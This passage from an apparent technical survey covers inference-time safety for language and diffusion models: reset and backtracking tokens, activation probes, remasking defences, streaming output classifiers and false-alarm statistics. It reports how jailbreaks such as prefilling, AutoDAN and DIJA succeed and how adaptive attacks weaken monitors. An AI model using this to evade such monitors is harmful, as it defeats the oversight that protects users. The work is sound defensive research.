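| Attack adapted to the reset token | 73.0 | 21.0 | 36.5 |

Backtracking works best under prefilling, which the training imitates. The AutoDAN row shows that a reset doesn't guarantee a safe second attempt. Only 15.5% of those responses had no reset, but 37.0% were harmful, so at least 21.5% of all responses were harmful after a reset. The disguised prompt was still there when the model started again. A service could avoid these failures by sending a standard refusal whenever the model resets, but users would lose any useful second attempt.

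The model also resets far more often than necessary. On plain requests, it reset about half the time, although the ordinary model was unsafe only 5.2% of the time. Zhang, Chi and colleagues attribute this to false alarms. None of their training pairs discouraged the model from replacing one safe response with another. Some resets may also follow careless openings. In one published example, the model wrote "Sure," then reset and asked the user to rephrase the request without violence.

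Unnecessary resets mainly slow generation. On harmful requests, users waited about a second longer for the first word that stayed in the response, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Lowering the reset token's logit by 5 removed most of the slowdown while keeping safety similar. On ordinary tasks, the model almost never reset.

The benefit was larger when the decoder sampled at random. With ten attempts at each request, the ordinary Llama model produced at least one unsafe response to 66% of requests, compared with 16% for the backtracking model. A model that can reset can start again when sampling leads it toward an unsafe response, although 16% is still high for plainly worded requests.

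### Taking back only part of the text

Restarting is wasteful if a model has written several good pages and one offensive phrase. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore had the model go back to the faulty passage and replace it, but the model had to repeat the passage before rewriting it. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) avoided this repetition with a shorter command in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*. Their model names the type of violation and then writes a token meaning "go back X tokens". Software removes those X tokens from the output, and the model continues from there. For this to work, the service has to hold back at least X tokens from the user.

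The training data was created by inserting harmful passages into good answers, so exactly how far the model should go back and what should come next were both known. The model was then trained with reinforcement learning, with another language model as the critic.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a response with no violation | +1 |
| Writes a violation and leaves it in | −1 |
| Removes a violation and continues well | +1 |
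| Removes a violation but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Removes text that contained no violation | −0.5 |

Suppose the model gives a passage a chance q of being a violation, and it can always write a good replacement. Going back is then worthwhile if

q − 0.5(1 − q) > (1 − q) − q

which means that q must be above about 43%. The model therefore has little reason to go back on a faint suspicion. It also earns the same reward for writing harmful text and correcting it as for never writing it, so it has an incentive to avoid the mistake only if the correction might fail.

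On harmful requests from the LMSYS collection of real conversations, the attack success rate (ASR) was 24–28% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 1–2% for models trained to backtrack. In one comparison, the ordinary model had an ASR of 24% and the trained model 1%. When Sel and colleagues prevented the trained model from using its backtracking tokens, its ASR rose to 18%, so most of the improvement came from corrections during the response rather than from better first drafts. When they blocked corrections only in the middle of the response, the ASR was 7%.

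The result didn't require an especially accurate critic. The ASR on LMSYS was still only 2–4% with a critic that was right 82% of the time on a validation set, instead of about 98%.

### Asking the model again partway through

A chat model's input contains a few fixed tokens, called the assistant header, that mark where the model's turn begins. In refusal training, the refusal nearly always comes straight after this header. *Any-Depth Alignment* exploits this pattern by inserting the header again in the middle of a response.

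In the simpler version, called Rethinking, the decoder pauses at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the response. It adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If they contain a refusal, the system shows the refusal and stops. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original response. Adding the header returns the model to the point where its refusal training is strongest, but the model can now use its own draft as evidence. Rethinking requires no training.

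The second version inserts the header and applies a linear probe to the model's internal activations at one of the header tokens, without waiting for the model to write a refusal. Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the reset token, trained the probe on about 10,000 harmful and 20,000 harmless conversations. It classified held-out examples with over 99.5% accuracy for every family of models they tried. Probes on the last word of the draft did consistently worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the start of the response and separated as the response got longer, which supports the idea that models recognise harm better once they have written some of it.

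The table extends the earlier comparison of Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful tokens. The middle column gives the lowest and highest refusal rates across the four sets of requests, and the last column gives the false alarm rate on XSTest, both in per cent.

| Method | Refusals after 500 harmful tokens | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0–1.3 | 14.0 |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3 | 12.8 |
| Rethinking | 79.2–93.6 | 6.2 |
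| Header probe | 99.7–100.0 | 0.4 |
| Asking the model if its text was harmful | 95.0–99.2 | 20.6 |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 91.0–94.9 | 1.3 |

The false alarm rates in the first two rows measure the model's own refusals, while those in the other rows measure only interruptions by the added check. A user of the probe would still get most of the model's own refusals, so the probe doesn't reduce over-refusal from 14.0% to 0.4%.

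Rethinking depends on the model's existing safety training. It restored the refusal rate to over 95% for Claude Sonnet 4 after 500 harmful tokens, but worked less well on a reasoning model from DeepSeek. The probe still detected nearly all the harmful text in that model, so the model's activations evidently carried the information, but the model didn't act on it.

The probe also held up better than recovery training under further fine-tuning. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate at 100 harmful tokens fell from 90% to 10%. The probe still caught more than 99% of cases after 1,000 steps. It is also fast, taking about 25 milliseconds per check even for long responses, while a separate guard model takes nearly 500 milliseconds to reread 10,000 tokens.

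Both versions stop the response but don't retract text that has already reached the user. In the tests against adversarial prompts, the system ran a check every 25 tokens, and an attack counted as successful only if no check led to a refusal. A response that the system stopped after 200 harmful tokens would therefore count as safe. Holding back each stretch of text until the next check would largely solve this, but would add a short delay.

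### DiffuGuard's random selection

A diffusion decoder can remove a word from the network's input by masking its position again, whereas the backtracking models keep retracted passages in theirs.

DiffuGuard, which Li and colleagues designed after finding that early words matter most, combines one measure that makes bad commitments less likely with another that removes them. The first changes which predictions the decoder commits. Instead of ranking them by confidence alone, it uses

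score = (1 − αₙ) · confidence + αₙ · (random number from 0 to 1)

αₙ = α₀ · (1 − (n − 1)/(N − 1))

where n is the current step and N the total number of steps. The random part is strongest at the first step and fades to nothing by the last. Li and colleagues call this "stochastic annealing remasking", but it only affects which positions stay masked and never reopens a committed one.

Suppose a compliant word has a confidence of 0.90 and a refusal word elsewhere in the row has 0.70. The usual decoder always ranks the compliant word first. With α₀ = 0.3, the setting for LLaDA, the refusal word ranks first about 14% of the time at the first step. By step 29 of 64, the random part is too small to change the order. This decline limits the damage to fluency, since the decoder still places most of the later words by confidence. But it also means that the method seldom produces a refusal when the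 network assigns it a much lower confidence than compliance.

### DiffuGuard's audit and repair

The second measure is meant for prompts that wrap a harmful request in a template. The system runs the network once on the underlying request and once on the full prompt, averages the hidden states in each case, and computes

divergence = 1 − cos(h_request, h_full)

If the two vectors point in the same direction, the divergence is 0. When it reaches 0.1 (an angle of about 26 degrees), the system starts a repair. It remasks a random 90% of the tokens in the first block, and the model refills them in eight extra steps. At each remasked position, the system also bans the previous token by setting its logit to minus infinity.

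The audit requires separating the underlying request from the text wrapped around it. That is easy in a benchmark, where the tester starts with a known request and adds the template. A real service receives only the finished prompt and would need another system to find the request inside it. If that system picks the wrong part, the divergence means little.

According to the published formula, the comparison also doesn't involve the text the model has just written. Both vectors come from the prompt, at or before the first denoising step, so the system could compute the result before it generates anything. The repair then treats every word in the block alike, so it works against safe text as well as harmful text. If the model has already refused, the system will probably remask "Sorry" and forbid the model from writing it in the same position again, though the model could still refuse in different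 words or begin one position later.

The table shows what each part contributed on LLaDA. WildJailbreak consists of disguised requests, while PAD and DIJA supply pieces of the response. The first three columns give the ASR and the last gives accuracy on school arithmetic, all as percentages.

| Version | WildJailbreak | PAD | DIJA | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 23.95 | 93.65 | 98.65 | 74.68 |
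| Random selection only | 21.00 | 90.00 | 98.08 | 71.65 |
| Audit and repair only | 23.95 | 63.08 | 51.92 | 74.53 |
| Both | 21.00 | 59.62 | 51.92 | 71.65 |

The repair produced nearly all the improvement on PAD and DIJA. On WildJailbreak it made no difference, and random selection helped by only three points.

The share of tokens that the system remasks strongly affects the attack success rate (ASR). On DIJA, ASR was 63.27% when the system remasked 75% of the block, 57.88% at 85%, and 26.54% at 95%. In a block of 128 tokens, going from 85% to 95% leaves about 6 old tokens in place instead of 19. Liao and Li saw leftover text have a similar effect on ordinary questions. It therefore seems better to remask nearly all of a draft that has gone wrong.

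Li and colleagues report that combining DiffuGuard with a self-reminder, a short safety instruction added to the prompt, lowered the average ASR from 47.9% to 14.7% over four models and six tests. DiffuGuard alone lowered it to 27.8%. Averaging their results for the self-reminder alone in the same way gives 33.1%, so it did almost as well as DiffuGuard. The two complement each other on LLaDA, where the self-reminder alone hardly helped against DIJA (97.50% ASR) but the combination lowered the ASR to 39.04%. On Dream, DiffuGuard did slightly better without the self-reminder.

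The experiments used 128-token responses, which the LLaDA models generated as a single block, so repairing the first block meant repairing the whole response. In a longer response with several blocks, this method would miss harm that first appears in the second block, and these results don't show how often that happens.

The defence also weakened against attacks that took the audit into account. In the strongest of these tests, the attack success rate under PAD rose from 24.42% to 65.58% for LLaDA and from 37.31% to 84.62% for Dream, even with the self-reminder. Other researchers who ran DiffuGuard found smaller gains or none.

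### Adaptive steering and one early check

In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) began by tracking risky tokens after LLaDA had committed them. They scored each token by how closely its internal representation matched a direction associated with harm. A committed token couldn't change, but its representation could, because the network reinterprets each token as the context around it fills up. In successful attacks, 80% of the tokens that were above a threshold when committed were still above it after 32 more steps, so further denoising did little to make them harmless.

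However, the figure for failed attacks was 64%. A draft can evidently contain many tokens that remain risky by this measure and still end safely, so persistent risk alone is a poor reason to reconsider a particular token.

Their method adjusts the network's activations throughout generation and checks the text once. At each step it averages the activations at the committed positions and measures how far the average lies along the harmful direction. The result, s, sets a gate:

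gate = (s − τ)/δ, kept between 0 and 1

For LLaDA, τ is 7.0. If δ were 2, a score of 6.5 would give a gate of 0, a score of 8 would give 0.5, and anything above 9 would give 1. The method then shifts the activations at every masked position along a vector that points from compliance towards refusal, in proportion to the gate. It doesn't alter positions that already hold a word. On a harmless request, the gate should stay at or near 0, so the model writes as usual.

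After the first block, 32 tokens into a 128-token response, a small classifier estimates the chance that the block is unsafe. For LLaDA, an estimate of 12% is enough to trigger remasking. This low threshold causes some false alarms but misses less harm. The system then remasks the entire block and 80% of the user's prompt, and the model fills in both again under steering.

On JailbreakBench, LLaDA's average ASR over three tests fell from 41.4% to 22.7%.

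| Test on LLaDA | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed adversarial prefix | 32.7 | 0.7 |
| PAP (persuasive rewording) | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| DIJA | 85.5 | 63.4 |

More than half of the fall in the average comes from the fixed prefix, and DIJA still succeeds most of the time. Dream barely changed overall, from 18.5% to 17.3%.

Reconsidering a response is of limited use if what caused it remains in the prompt, which is why DIJA is so hard to repair. When the method was tested without remasking the prompt, the ASR was 82.0%, only 3.5 points lower than with no defence. The system still discarded the harmful block and steered the model towards refusal, but the template left in the prompt led the model back to much the same answer.

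Masking the prompt removes the cause but also much of the question. When Lee and colleagues raised the masked share from 60% to 100% on Dream, the attack success rate under DIJA fell from 77.9% to 26.5%, while refusals on XSTest rose only from 13.2% to 17.0%. They take this to mean that the model still handles harmless requests well. But a model that has lost most of the question may answer a different one without refusing, which the refusal rate wouldn't show. Measuring whether answers to falsely flagged requests are still relevant would show whether this happens.

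On Dream, checking a quarter of the way through the response gave an ASR of 59.3% under DIJA, compared with 76% for checking at the end. Repeating the check after every block on LLaDA lowered the ASR from 59.3% to 52.6% but raised the extra computation from 19.5% to 39.4%, and Lee and colleagues decided that one check was enough. The extra checks might well be worth it for an operator worried about harm that appears late in long responses.

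### Revision built for quality

Most methods for revising committed tokens have nothing to do with safety. Their developers wanted to correct mistakes such as "She sell".

The sampler by Wang, Schiff and colleagues, called ReMDM, gives each filled position a chance σ of returning to the mask at every step. To keep to its schedule, it has to fill the gaps faster. If a share a of the positions is full and the schedule calls for b after this step, it fills each masked position with probability

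(b − (1 − σ)a) / (1 − a)

Suppose a step should take the row from 50% full (a = 0.5) to 60% full (b = 0.6), and each committed word has a 10% chance of being reopened (σ = 0.1). Each masked position then has a 0.30 chance of being filled, compared with 0.20 without remasking, because the sampler reopens 5% of the row and must fill 15% to reach 60%. The basic version picks the words to reopen at random, so a refusal word is as likely to be reopened as any other. At σ = 0.02, a word committed at the start has a 13% chance of never being reopened in 100 steps, although the model may put the same word back each time.

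RemeDi, from 2025, is more selective about which words to reconsider. Its network produces a prediction and a confidence score for every position, including those already filled, and words with low scores are masked again. It was trained first to spot incorrect tokens, then with reinforcement learning on whole trajectories. CORE, from 2026, needs no training. It hides parts of the surrounding text, finds words that become unlikely under the model without that context, and revises those first.

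LLaDA2.1, the successor to Bie and colleagues' LLaDA2.0, can skip the mask altogether. If x̂ᵢ is the network's top prediction for a position that already holds xᵢ, the decoder makes a direct replacement when

x̂ᵢ ≠ xᵢ and p(x̂ᵢ) > threshold

This lets it commit words quickly and correct them later.

Nobody appears to have published a test of how any of these four methods affects refusal. Their developers mainly evaluated text quality, mathematics, code and speed. All except the basic form of ReMDM favour words that fit the rest of the draft, which suggests that a complete refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" should be very stable, because each part predicts the others. A fluent set of harmful instructions would be equally stable, and a single "sorry" in a draft that otherwise complies would be a likely target for correction. Revision of this kind would tend to finish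 whatever most of the draft had started, making the response more consistent but not necessarily safer.

If so, it would conflict with decoding rules that insert a refusal word early. RAEC can commit "sorry" even where the network gives another word a much higher probability. A decoder that replaces unlikely words might then replace "sorry" a few steps later, unless the rest of the response had already changed to fit the refusal.

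Researchers could test this directly by running the same harmful and harmless requests with revision on and off, then counting how many refusals the decoder withdrew and how many harmful drafts it repaired. They would need both counts because the two effects could cancel out and leave the attack success rate unchanged.

### Reopening harm but not refusals

An obvious compromise is an asymmetric rule. Let H be the positions that a detector marks as harmful and R the positions that belong to a refusal. The decoder may remask position i only if

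i is in H and i is not in R

This is meant to make refusal absorbing without making harm permanent.

Suppose a user asks for a fake bank message to steal passwords. Partway through generation, the decoder has committed "I can't" at the start and part of the fake message at the end. The rows below are invented, and the free-revision row shows one of several possible outcomes.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
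|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | I | can't | □ | □ | click | here | to | unlock |
| Permanent commitment | I | can't | wait | , | click | here | to | unlock |
| Free revision | Your | card | is | blocked | click | here | to | unlock |
| Asymmetric rule | I | can't | write | a | message | like | that | . |

Under permanent commitment, the harmful words stay and the model changes the refusal to fit them. Free revision lets the model remove the refusal, because "I can't" fits badly with the rest of the text. The asymmetric rule keeps the first two positions and reopens positions 5 to 8, so the model has six positions in which to complete the refusal.

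Now suppose the request is the harmless one about a frozen computer process. The word "kill" has led the model to commit "I can't" by mistake, and the detector correctly finds nothing harmful.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | I | can't | □ | □ | end | the | process | . |
| Free revision | Open | Task | Manager | and | end | the | process | . |
| Asymmetric rule | I | can't | help | you | end | the | process | . |

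The lock turned a half-complete correct answer into a refusal. Such errors accumulate because the decoder can enter a refusal at any step but can't leave it. If a harmless request had a 0.2% chance of triggering a mistaken refusal at each of 64 steps, about 12% of such requests would end in one.

The rule also depends on recognising a refusal correctly. A fake bank message could begin "Sorry, your account is locked." If the decoder identified refusals from a list of words, it would protect the opening of text it should remove.

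Several of the methods above also make it easier to change an answer into a refusal than to undo a mistaken refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* can turn an answer into a refusal, but not the reverse. Lee and colleagues' check reopens only text that looks unsafe. In Sel and colleagues' reward scheme, a mistaken refusal contains no violation, so the model gets the full +1 for keeping it and −0.5 for taking it back. They tested the model's usefulness on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, where this problem would hardly show up. DiffuGuard is the exception because its repair can reopen any text, including a refusal.

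Whether to lock refusals depends on the errors a review would make. Suppose a model produces 1,000 refusals, of which 900 are correct and 100 are mistaken, and a review withdraws 80% of the mistaken ones and 1% of the correct ones. The review would help 80 people who should have been helped, and give 9 people harmful answers. Locking is the better policy if a harmful answer is more than about nine times as bad as a mistaken refusal, which is surely true for weapons instructions but probably not for mildly rude jokes. Attackers would also look for requests on which the review fails, so the 1% rate could be much higher in practice.

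A less rigid rule would let the decoder withdraw a refusal, but only on much stronger evidence than it needs to reopen harmful text. For example, it might reopen a passage when the estimated risk is above 10%, but reopen a refusal only when the estimated risk of answering is below 0.1%. The risk of answering should be estimated from the request alone, because the draft may contain harmful words that make compliance look natural. If the request passes, the decoder can discard the draft and start over. RECAP's results suggest that a model can be trained both to correct harmful text and to withdraw needless refusals, but nobody seems to have tried the equivalent for revision in diffusion models.

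## How can drift or tampering be detected while a response is generated?

A response can go wrong during generation through drift or tampering. In drift, the model writes every token, and its own steps lead to harm. For example, Wang and colleagues observed refusal words fading in LLaDA. In tampering, someone else changes the partial response, and the model continues from text it didn't write.

A drift detector needs some estimate of h, the chance that the finished response is harmful, whereas a tampering detector only has to establish whether the model wrote the text itself. A tampering detector will therefore miss a harmful response that the model wrote unaided, and it may flag a harmless change, such as an opening bracket that a user supplies to get an answer in a data format.

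### Forecasts from before the first token

Some detectors read the network's internal activations before it has written anything. A diffusion model gives them an extra place to look, because the network computes an internal state for every masked position in the response as well as for every word of the prompt. Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, use both in a detector called ReFuse. It averages the final-layer states over the prompt, averages them separately over the masked positions, and passes each average to its own linear classifier. If the classifiers give harmfulness scores p₁ (prompt) and p₂ (masked positions), the system refuses when

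λ · p₁ + (1 − λ) · p₂ ≥ τ

They trained the classifiers on 1,024 plainly worded harmful requests and 1,024 harmless ones, then chose λ and τ on held-out examples to balance missed harm against mistaken refusals. The table gives LLaDA's attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Test | No defence | Prompt only | Masked positions only | ReFuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 100.00 | 1.67 | 30.00 | 0.56 |
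| ReNeLLM | 100.00 | 23.33 | 39.44 | 14.44 |
| DIJA | 97.14 | 63.43 | 6.29 | 8.57 |
| Average of nine tests | 63.29 | 11.27 | 11.58 | 3.31 |

The two classifiers are about equally good on average, but they miss different things. DIJA's template hides the request from the prompt classifier, but the masked positions already reflect what the model is about to write. Adding the scores can also catch a request that neither classifier would flag alone. For example, with λ = 0.5 and τ = 0.4, scores of 0.45 and 0.42 trigger a refusal, although each is below the usual cut-off of 0.5.

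ReFuse refused under 1% of ordinary benchmark questions on LLaDA, and over-refusal on XSTest rose from 12.22% to 15.56%. It was much less effective on Dream, where the average attack success rate was 13.23% and ReNeLLM succeeded 87.22% of the time. Masked positions helped little there, since the classifier that used only these positions missed every ReNeLLM request.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, looked for a similar signal in left-to-right models. They took pairs of requests that differ in one key word, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. They copied internal states from the harmful run into the harmless one, a few layers at a time, and checked whether the model refused the harmless request. Across 40 such pairs, copying had the strongest effect in the middle layers at the tokens just after the harmful word. The effect was weaker at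 the last token of the prompt, which many earlier detectors use.

A left-to-right network computes each token's state from that token and the ones before it. Text added after a harmful request therefore can't change the states computed while reading the request. The SALO detector searches those states for the refusal pattern. It stacks the activations from a window of layers into a grid of layers by token positions. It then slides small filters over the grid, each three layers high and two, three or five tokens wide, and keeps each filter's strongest response. A final linear layer turns these values into a score.

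Hu and colleagues trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts, excluding those marked as jailbreaks. They set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of harmless XSTest questions. Across three models and three kinds of attack (prefilling, GCG and AutoDAN), SALO detected 85.4–100% of attempts, while an ordinary linear probe detected 32.0–99.2%. SALO still detected 84.3% of attempts when an attacker optimised prompts against it, and many of the prompts it missed no longer contained a harmful request. A 10% false-alarm rate is high, but it should be lower on ordinary traffic because XSTest consists of questions that sound dangerous. SALO also depends on the model understanding the request, so it can miss a request written in a code that the model doesn't decode.

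When Hu and colleagues averaged over the grid instead of keeping the strongest response, detection of AutoDAN on Llama fell from 100% to 0%. ReFuse averages over positions, which could also dilute a signal confined to a few of them. This may be less of a problem in a diffusion network, which spreads information in both directions.

SALO's "trajectory" runs through the layers and tokens of the request, so like ReFuse it forecasts the outcome without monitoring the response. Before generation, the most any detector can determine about the outcome is the starting value of h. If h is 0.10, one response in ten will be harmful, and nothing yet exists that could show which one. Refusing the request prevents that response but also blocks nine harmless ones. *ForeSight* (2026) predicts the outcome from the internal state after the first token, so it can account for one random choice but none of the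 later ones.

### Following the response step by step

A detector has to keep monitoring throughout generation to catch drift that begins later. Rahimi and colleagues developed a signal for this, SRI (Step-Wise Refusal Internal Dynamics), which measures how the model's refusal-related internal states change at each generation step. It works for both left-to-right and diffusion models. The measurements form a curve over time that can show a refusal forming, weakening, recovering or failing. The "incomplete internal recovery" mentioned earlier is a pattern in this curve.

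SRI Guard uses the signal to classify responses. It generalised to attacks outside its training data and performed about as well as the best existing detectors, with less than a hundredth of their computing overhead. Of the detectors covered here, it comes closest to measuring drift directly, because it follows the refusal itself instead of scoring the request once.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, look for hesitation instead. At each denoising step of a diffusion model, they average the internal states over the whole sequence and apply a linear probe. The probe returns a signed margin d, negative for safe and positive for unsafe, with a size that shows how far the state is from the boundary. A step counts as hesitant if the margin is smaller than a threshold τ:

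n = number of steps with |d| < τ

If n is at most λ, a majority vote over all the steps decides. Otherwise, a larger probe decides using only the steps from the first hesitant one to the last. Here is an invented run with τ = 0.5 and λ = 2.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −1.2 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Hesitant? | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

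The vote would be five to three for safe, even though the last two steps are clearly on the unsafe side. But n is 4, so the larger probe decides, using steps 3 to 6.

Liu and colleagues trained the larger probe only on runs where the simple probe was uncertain about at least one step. Because a probe is too confident on examples it was trained on, they found these runs by splitting the training set into parts and scoring each part with a simple probe trained on the others. They then trained the final simple probe on the whole training set.

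Hesitation did identify hard cases. The simple probe's accuracy score was about 30 points lower on the most hesitant runs than on the least hesitant ones. On WildGuardMix, a set with many disguised requests, 64–88% of the escalated cases were adversarial, compared with 47% of the whole set. The table gives macro-F1 scores for LLaDA-Instruct. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes, with 100 being perfect. For the last column, the detectors were trained on WildGuardMix and tested on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts.

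| Detector | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | Trained on the first, tested on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last step only | 86.6 | 76.0 | 66.5 |
| Linear probe, vote over all steps | 87.6 | 76.6 | 67.1 |
| Recurrent network over all steps | 87.9 | 87.6 | 72.2 |
| D²-Monitor, attention version | 89.3 | 90.1 | 75.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, fine-tuned | 89.9 | 90.4 | 80.4 |

Voting over all the steps scores at most a point higher than using the last step alone, so a simple probe gains little from the trajectory. Most of the improvement comes from passing difficult runs to a better probe. A small language model still does slightly better than D²-Monitor on familiar data and clearly better on unfamiliar data, though D²-Monitor has less than a thousandth as many parameters.

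The vote and the count of hesitant steps both need the complete run, so the method can withhold a finished response but can't interrupt one while it is being generated. Liu and colleagues also warn that an attacker could look for prompts that keep hesitation low, in which case the decision would depend on the weaker probe.

### Recognising drift or recognising the request?

D²-Monitor learns from labels that mark each *prompt* as harmful or harmless, so the correct answer for a harmful prompt is "unsafe" even when the model refuses it perfectly. ReFuse and SALO also learn from labels on requests. All three may therefore recognise dangerous requests very well without being able to tell whether a response is drifting.

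Training a guard on labeled responses doesn't guarantee that it can detect drift. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), almost all the harmful responses in typical collections are harmful from the start, so a guard can do well in tests using only the prompt. A guard can also learn the vocabulary of a dangerous subject instead of the difference between harmful and harmless answers about it. It will then interrupt a harmless chemistry answer because it contains the same words as a harmful one.

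More precise labels would help. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) describes FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompt-and-response pairs with labels on individual tokens. The paper's own method uses a small classifier to score the partial response at a few checkpoints. The paper argues for waiting until generation has begun because a classifier that sees only the prompt has to reject every request that could draw harmful output from any model, including requests that the model in use would handle safely.

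A fair test of drift detection would compare safe and harmful responses to the same prompt, since repeated sampling produces both for many requests. A detector that has only learned to recognise requests would score both about the same, whereas one that tracks the response should score them increasingly differently as the text gets longer.

### Classifiers that read the output as it streams

Several developers have built classifiers that check a response while the user is receiving it. Alibaba's Qwen team describes one in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The guard first checks the user's prompt, and the surrounding software determines whether the conversation may continue. If the conversation continues, the guard labels each new token safe, unsafe or controversial, and the software can stop the response at any token.

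Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an output classifier that, as *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) summarises it, scores the partial response at each token and can halt generation. The developers generated its training examples from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless topics. Including the harmless list improved robustness by over 40%. It helps because the developers set the threshold by how many harmless queries the classifier blocks. A classifier that recognises harmless chemistry blocks fewer of these queries, so it can use a stricter threshold for everything else. The developers also reduced false alarms by adding topics that an earlier version had wrongly blocked and retraining.

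The next version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), tests linear probes on the model's own activations. For a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. This is less than 0.001% of the 54 billion operations the model itself needs, at roughly two per parameter. On a fixed collection of jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the probes were about as robust as separately fine-tuned classifiers. They performed best when they smoothed the score over neighbouring tokens and when training gave more weight to the most informative tokens, and they performed worse when they used fewer layers.

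A probe also saves time. A separate guard model adds its own running time to the response, but a probe runs alongside the main model, so the delay is only

max(time for the model, time for the probe)

In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes that read the model's activations took under 1 millisecond in tests, while generation took 50–500 milliseconds. According to the paper, people using an ordinary interface can't see these activations. But they can still learn from what the service blocks, and BarrierSteer, which also read activations, did much worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones.

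Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds. The probe alone decides cases that score below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and a more expensive language model examines the cases in between. If 3% of responses fell between the thresholds, the operator would pay to run the language model only on those. However, a harmful response that scores below the lower threshold never reaches the language model.

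How often to check is a compromise. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that single tokens carry too little meaning, making decisions unstable and false alarms frequent, especially in long reasoning, where evidence builds up slowly. It checks each completed sentence while the model writes the next, and releases only sentences that pass. *FreoStream* (2026) notes that any streaming guard lacks the text that comes next, so it may block a sensitive passage that leads into a warning and miss an attack that is not yet apparent. Waiting for a full sentence reduces this problem, but the warning can still come a paragraph later.

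### False alarms add up

Frequent checks also create a statistical problem. Suppose a guard checks a 128-token response after every token, and each check has a 0.1% chance of flagging harmless text. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999¹²⁸ = 0.12

so the guard interrupts about 12% of harmless responses. Real checks aren't independent, because each one rereads most of the same text. If they all succeeded or failed together, the rate would be just 0.1%. Without knowing how they are related, an operator can only say that it is at most 128 × 0.1%, or 12.8%.

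The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence before each check raises an alarm. To keep the total false-alarm rate below 0.1%, each of the 128 checks would need a rate below 0.0008%. This works regardless of how the checks are related, but it misses more harm, and the operator has to fix the number of checks in advance.

A test that is valid at any stopping time avoids that last restriction. The guard keeps a running total of evidence, W, which starts at 1 and changes with each check. Suppose a check gives an alert 10% of the time on harmless text and 40% of the time on harmful text. After an alert, the guard multiplies W by 0.4/0.1 = 4. After no alert, it multiplies W by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. On harmless text, the expected multiplier is

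0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.67 = 1

which makes W a martingale. By the inequality from the discussion of risk, a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes below zero has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. If the guard raises the alarm only at that point, it interrupts at most 0.1% of harmless responses, whether it checks 10 times or 10,000.

The drawback is slower detection. Five alerts in a row from the start would push the total past 1,000 (4⁵ = 1,024), but if harmful text triggers alerts on 40% of checks, the total typically takes over 20 checks to get there. That many checks cover a couple of sentences if the guard checks every token, or a couple of pages if it checks every sentence.

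Late drift takes even longer to detect. During 50 harmless checks, W typically shrinks to about 0.00001, and if the text then turns harmful, the guard needs nearly 60 more checks to reach the threshold. The guard can detect late drift sooner by starting a new test at each of the 128 positions and averaging their totals. The average is still a martingale that starts at 1. One test now has to reach 128,000 by itself, but the test that starts when the text turns harmful does so in about 38 checks because the harmless opening hasn't shrunk its total.

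All of this assumes that the alert rate on harmless text never exceeds 10%, *whatever came before*, so an average of 10% isn't enough. The answer to a nurse's question about overdoses might trigger alerts at half the checks, and W would then reach 1,000 after about 14 checks. Alerts on successive tokens tend to cluster in such an answer, so the assumption is likely to fail where false alarms matter most.

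An operator can account for the dependence between checks by calibrating on whole responses. The operator runs the guard on a set of harmless responses and records the highest score each one reaches. If there are 999 responses and the threshold is the highest of their scores, a new harmless response has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it. This requires only that the new response comes from the same mix as the old ones and that the guard checks both in the same way. *CheckVLA* (2026) applies the principle to robots. It sets a single false-alarm limit of 5% for a whole task, and its detectors came within 0.2 percentage points of that target. *Constitutional Classifiers++* likewise sets its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations, so the limit doesn't apply separately to each token.

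False alarms can still be concentrated in one topic even when the overall rate is low. If 1% of traffic is about medicine and all the false alarms fall there, an overall rate of 0.1% means the guard interrupts one medical answer in ten. Neither approach guarantees that the guard will catch harm, since both limit only how often it interrupts harmless text.

### Comparing the text with earlier predictions

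A drift detector may miss tampering if the altered text looks harmless so far. A consistency check instead compares the text with the model's own earlier predictions. The provider's software saves the model's top prediction for each position at one step, then raises an alarm if too many of these differ from the text in those positions at a later step.

In the six-position example from the beginning, the predictions at step 2 were already "Sorry, I can't help." If the row later held different words at five of those positions, the model's own sampling would be unlikely to have caused the change. The check needs some tolerance because predictions also change during normal generation. One step earlier, for example, the network had favoured "Sure" for the first position. The check is therefore most informative where the network was already confident.

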